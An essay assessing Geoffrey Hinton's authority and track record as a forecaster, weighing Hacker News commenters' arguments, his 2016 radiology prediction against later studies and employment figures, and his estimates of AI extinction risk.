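Hinton said of his warnings that the prize "will make people take me more seriously," according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton*. On the telephone in October, he had hoped more narrowly that it would make him more credible when he said that chatbots really understand what they are saying. In drpossum's thread, reducesuffering posted an exchange in which Hinton told an interviewer much the same about the prize's effect on his warnings. The user Eliezer wrote "THAT will help" and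 thanked the committee, probably referring to the warnings, though the comment doesn't mention them.

Neither of them reported taking Hinton more seriously than before, nor did anyone else in the thread. Many commenters lowered their opinion of the prize instead. dev1ycan thought the choice had discredited "the only nobel that actually mattered", and xqcgrek2 wrote that the committee had made itself a joke. These readers thought the judges were following a fashion, so the prize gave Hinton no extra authority with them. Most of them argued about the award and didn't mention his warnings, whereas a 2023 Slashdot story about his resignation had at least started an argument about the dangers of AI.

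## September 2025: his authority and his record of forecasts

In an interview with the Financial Times, Hinton predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment and a huge rise in profits. "It will make a few people much ..." he said, and he blamed capitalism rather than AI. The interview had appeared by 6 September, when Fortune (2025) quoted it. The user cs702 submitted it to HN, where commenters argued about the economics and about whether Hinton's forecasts deserved any trust.

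A copy of the thread on frontpage, an HN mirror, has 41 points and about 120 comments. Moderators may have merged several submissions into it, although the copy contains no notice from them. Two users posted separate links to archived versions of the article, and several comments respond to the prediction about wealth as if it were the headline, though the thread's title is only "Interview with Geoffrey Hinton". A merger would also help explain the high ratio of comments to points, since it can add a submission's comments without its points, but a heated argument could produce the same ratio.

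protocolture called the prediction "a nothing statement", because a few people had been getting rich and everyone else poorer anyway. Gimpei and pkrecker replied that median incomes in the United States have risen, and they are right about the past. Hinton's argument, however, is that AI differs from earlier machines. In a public interview that July, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) transcribes, he said that when machines replaced physical strength, people moved to jobs that needed intellect. Once AI replaces intellect too, "what else have we got?"

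nirui had a better objection. If one company can replace its workers with AI, so can its competitors, and competition should then eat into the extra profit. nirui thought mass unemployment was possible but a huge rise in profits was not guaranteed. visarga similarly argued that everyone would have AI, so it would give nobody an advantage. dns_snek answered that people don't own AI but rent it from the companies that spent billions training it, and that those companies could raise the price. Who gets richer therefore depends partly on how many companies can supply the best models, and Hinton's research gives him no special insight into that.

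Hinton was also less cautious about the economy than about AI in general. cs702 approvingly quoted the end of the interview, where Hinton says that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". But he had introduced his own prediction about workers with the words "What's actually going to happen".

### The case for and against his authority

polotics put the main objection most clearly. They called trust in Hinton's economic views a halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who excels at one thing will be good at others. This is a strong objection to his forecast about unemployment, but a weaker one to his views on what neural networks can learn to do.

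bigyabai went further and asked for a second opinion from someone who specialises in LLMs. They said Hinton had admitted that he didn't understand how LLMs or the transformer, the network design behind them, work. bigyabai gave no source. Researchers often say that nobody fully understands what happens inside a trained network, but that applies to the specialists as well. Hinton is also less of an outsider than the comment implies. In the 1980s he trained a small network to complete statements about two family trees, an early ancestor of today's language models.

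glitchc defended him after nurettin called him "a poster boy who rode on the success of others", naming LeCun and the AI company DeepMind. The chronology is against nurettin, because Hinton had done his best-known work long before DeepMind existed. But glitchc's list of achievements also contains mistakes. Hinton did not supervise LeCun's doctorate, which LeCun completed in Paris in 1987 before joining him in Toronto as a postdoc. LeCun had already published his own version of backpropagation, so he was hardly ignorant of machine learning until Hinton taught him. Nor did Hinton invent unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in unlabelled data and is older than his career. glitchc was right that Ilya Sutskever was his student and that Hinton kept working on neural networks when few others would.

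Hinton is still a major scientist once the list is corrected, but even a fully accurate list wouldn't show that he is good at forecasting. theologic mentioned his two great prizes and said that other researchers had cited him five times as often as Stuart Russell, but prizes and citations don't show forecasting skill either. His decades of persistence are more relevant, because they amounted to a prediction that neural networks would eventually work, and he was right. But one correct prediction is not much of a record. As eloisant pointed out, when many people predict different futures, some of them are bound to be right. gobdovan suspected that the confidence that kept Hinton going also led to his worst forecasts, since academics can get credit for a bold idea even if it takes decades to prove useful.

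aswegs8 cited *Superforecasting*, a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, for the claim that experts often predict large developments worse than laymen do. Tetlock's main evidence about experts is in his earlier *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected forecasts from 284 of them over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance, simple statistical rules beat them, and the famous ones tended to do worse. But they did better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing, so aswegs8 overstated the case against them. The forecasts were also about politics and economics, which makes them more relevant to what Hinton says about jobs than to what he says about neural networks. theologic, who admires Tetlock, added that the writer Nassim Taleb thinks his methods handle rare, extreme events badly. Human extinction would be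 such an event.

gobdovan found Hinton "too speculative and inconsistent" and preferred Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. According to gobdovan, Hinton once said that AI would not manage drawing or music, then called it creative when image generators appeared, and now recommends carpentry as the last job AI will automate. gobdovan gave no sources for this. Russell may well be the more careful speaker, but he also believes that people could lose control of AI, and he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Hinton didn't. A reader who trusts Russell over Hinton has no less reason to worry.

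nradov made the bluntest attack, calling Hinton "the same clown" who had said to stop training radiologists and saying that demand for them was now higher than ever. dang told nradov to leave out the name-calling and added, "Your comment would be fine without that first bit."

### The radiology forecast

Hinton made the forecast on a conference stage in 2016, and chubot quoted it at length in the thread. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, and that people should stop training radiologists immediately.

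The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage, including Yoshua Bengio, objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was that AI would read medical images without human help, and Hinton was qualified to make it. Whether to stop training radiologists also depends on things such as what else they do, who is liable for mistakes and how many scans patients will need. The ten years ended in late 2026.

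For some narrow tasks, Hinton was right almost immediately. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most radiology models detect only one condition in one kind of image. Gans, drawing on Mousa's article, notes that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and know which question to ask each one.

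A general system would avoid that problem, but in 2025 general systems were much worse than radiologists at hard cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) gave 50 difficult cases to radiologists, trainees and five leading general-purpose chatbots. The radiologists got 83 percent right, the trainees 45 percent and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. The result counts against Hinton's five-year forecast, but developers have released much stronger models since, so it doesn't show how well AI reads scans in late 2026.

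The 2026 studies are more favourable to AI but don't settle the matter either. Hall's *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (2026) reports that a model scored 89 percent on a measure called AUC when researchers tested it on outside data. Given a random patient with prostate cancer and a random patient without it, the model assigns the higher risk to the patient with cancer 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is a good score, but it doesn't alone show whether the model beats a radiologist. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that radiologists detected brain aneurysms better when they used an algorithm alongside their own reading.

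The system closest to what Hinton described is First Read, an experimental one that drafts a complete report from a scan. Its maker, Aidoc, released a study on 30 November that covered more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The specialists who reviewed the reports didn't know which ones were written with the system. But the study measured the quality of radiologists' work with First Read, while Hinton claimed that AI would do better than radiologists.

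He was therefore right about some individual conditions, but wrong that AI would surpass radiologists at reading scans in general within five years. It is still uncertain whether it did so within ten.

The evidence on employment is much clearer. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years and that there is still a large shortage. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, according to Gans, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third in that time, so the real increase was nearer a tenth. *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (Dans, 2026) puts the rise in demand for radiologists at 26 percent.

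The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) says that the San Francisco Bay Area is 600 "imaging techs" short. This widely shared figure doesn't belong in the argument about Hinton's forecast, because imaging techs operate the scanners and his forecast was about the doctors who read the results.

Radiologists can also keep their jobs while AI takes over some of their work. According to Gans, diagnosis fills only about a third of their time, and they spend the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI halved the time they spend on diagnosis, the same staff could handle 20 percent more patients. Over a decade, demand growth of less than 2 percent a year would absorb that increase. Even if AI did all the diagnosis, the same staff could handle only 50 percent more patients.

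A radiologist with twenty years' experience made a related point in *The A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be with You Soon* (Workaccount2, 2025), an HN thread from that May. They expected that AI would not replace them in the ten or so years left in their career. Every day they saw something new to them on a scan, and they dealt with it by talking to the patient and the referring doctor and comparing earlier studies. They concluded that when AI can do their job, "it can do everyone else's job as well". They also thought AI could help prevent some mistakes. A radiologist who finds pneumonia in one lung may stop looking and miss a collapse in the other, while a program that checks only for collapsed lungs would not stop for that reason.

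chubot thought Hinton's words had done harm, and knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. The Decoder similarly argues that patients could have suffered badly if medicine had taken his advice. Medicine didn't take it, as the record number of training places shows. In *Geoffrey Hinton said machine learning would outperform radiologists by now* (Hard_Space, 2024), an earlier HN thread with 52 points and 108 comments, napoleoncomplex observed that many medical specialties are short of staff and that fear of AI is not an important cause. The advice would still have been bad for anyone who followed it. A doctor who began the usual five years of American radiology training in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, in time for several years of rising pay.

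### His concession and the argument about adoption

Hinton has admitted he was partly wrong. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In the July interview he said he had been "wrong by about a factor of three" and partly blamed the conservatism of the medical profession. Tripling his original five years would move the deadline to about 2031.

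Hinton's clarification is a better defense of his prediction than of his advice. If he was talking only about image analysis, it didn't follow that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who spend most of their time on other work.

Hinton's defenders in the frontpage copy relied heavily on the difference between what a technology can do and how quickly people adopt it. theologic argued that Hinton was "100% correct" about the technology and that regulation and doctors protecting their incomes had held back its adoption. dinfinity gave less conspiratorial reasons, including slow certification and unsettled liability. ionwake didn't see why anyone should care if Hinton's forecast was off by a couple of years.

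There is good evidence for the barriers. The post *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* examined ten AI products and found that only one had a billing code, which a hospital needs to charge extra for using the product. Even that one required human labour. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover errors by AI. Gans adds that developers who retrain an approved model need approval again. But he also says that many conditions don't have enough well-labelled images to train a reliable model, so theologic went too far in saying that nothing technical stood in the way.

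The reasons for the delay affect how much we can infer from radiology about other jobs. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually easy to automate, so their survival should make people more confident about everyone else's jobs. The title of the post on billing codes states the opposite view. If licensing, insurance and billing rules protected radiologists, their survival is weak evidence about translators or programmers, who have no such protection. Gans's argument is stronger for jobs that, like radiology, consist of many different tasks.

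chubot compared the forecast with the predictions about self-driving cars from 2012 to 2016, which they called "comically wrong". dinfinity replied that Waymo was already operating driverless taxis. Both forecasts were badly late, but anyone who concluded from the delay that driverless cars would never arrive was wrong too.

### What Hinton said next

A search found no HN thread about Hinton from 2026, though there may have been one. But he kept making forecasts, and some of them relate to what commenters had said AI couldn't do.

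At the end of 2025 he predicted that AI would become able to replace many more jobs in 2026 (Fortune, 2025). This prediction is more careful than his advice about radiologists, because AI can become able to do a job long before an employer replaces anyone. It is also harder to check, since employment figures alone can't disprove it.

In the September thread, ggm was surprised that Hinton considered AI intelligent "by any measure", and said it only puts together answers that meet people's needs. imiric thought it merely mimicked intelligence. In the May thread about radiologists, a programmer complained that LLMs could only "tell me stuff I already know", but that complaint is out of date. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an AI proved a theorem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that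 nobody had thought to apply to it. The proof doesn't settle what intelligence is, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still objected that LLM researchers are creating "interactive fiction", not beings. But Uehreka had pointed out in September that a machine can take someone's job whether or not it meets anyone's definition of intelligence.

Hinton predicted at the same event that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade. This prediction is more likely to be too cautious than too bold. He has underestimated how fast AI would improve before, since until 2023 he thought machines smarter than people were decades away. He did expect hospitals to change faster than they have, but critics who cite radiology tend to wrongly present him as someone who always expects too much of AI too soon.

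His best-known estimate is harder to judge. In July 2025 he agreed that he put the risk of catastrophe within twenty years at about 20 percent, but said that such numbers "are all just gut feelings". In June 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he still held to his December 2024 estimate of a 10 to 20 percent risk of extinction within thirty years. That September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of doom hurtful, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). He also told CBS News that they were irresponsible and not based on science.

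Hinton replied in the Guardian in October. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, he said he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He argued that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over. That is a fair reason to take even a rough estimate seriously, but only if it is roughly right, which Huang disputes. Constantin (2026) reports in *We're creating alien beings* that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

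Hinton's radiology forecast had a deadline, so people could check it. His estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within thirty years can't be checked in the same way, because he considers survival more likely, and humanity surviving wouldn't show that he was wrong.
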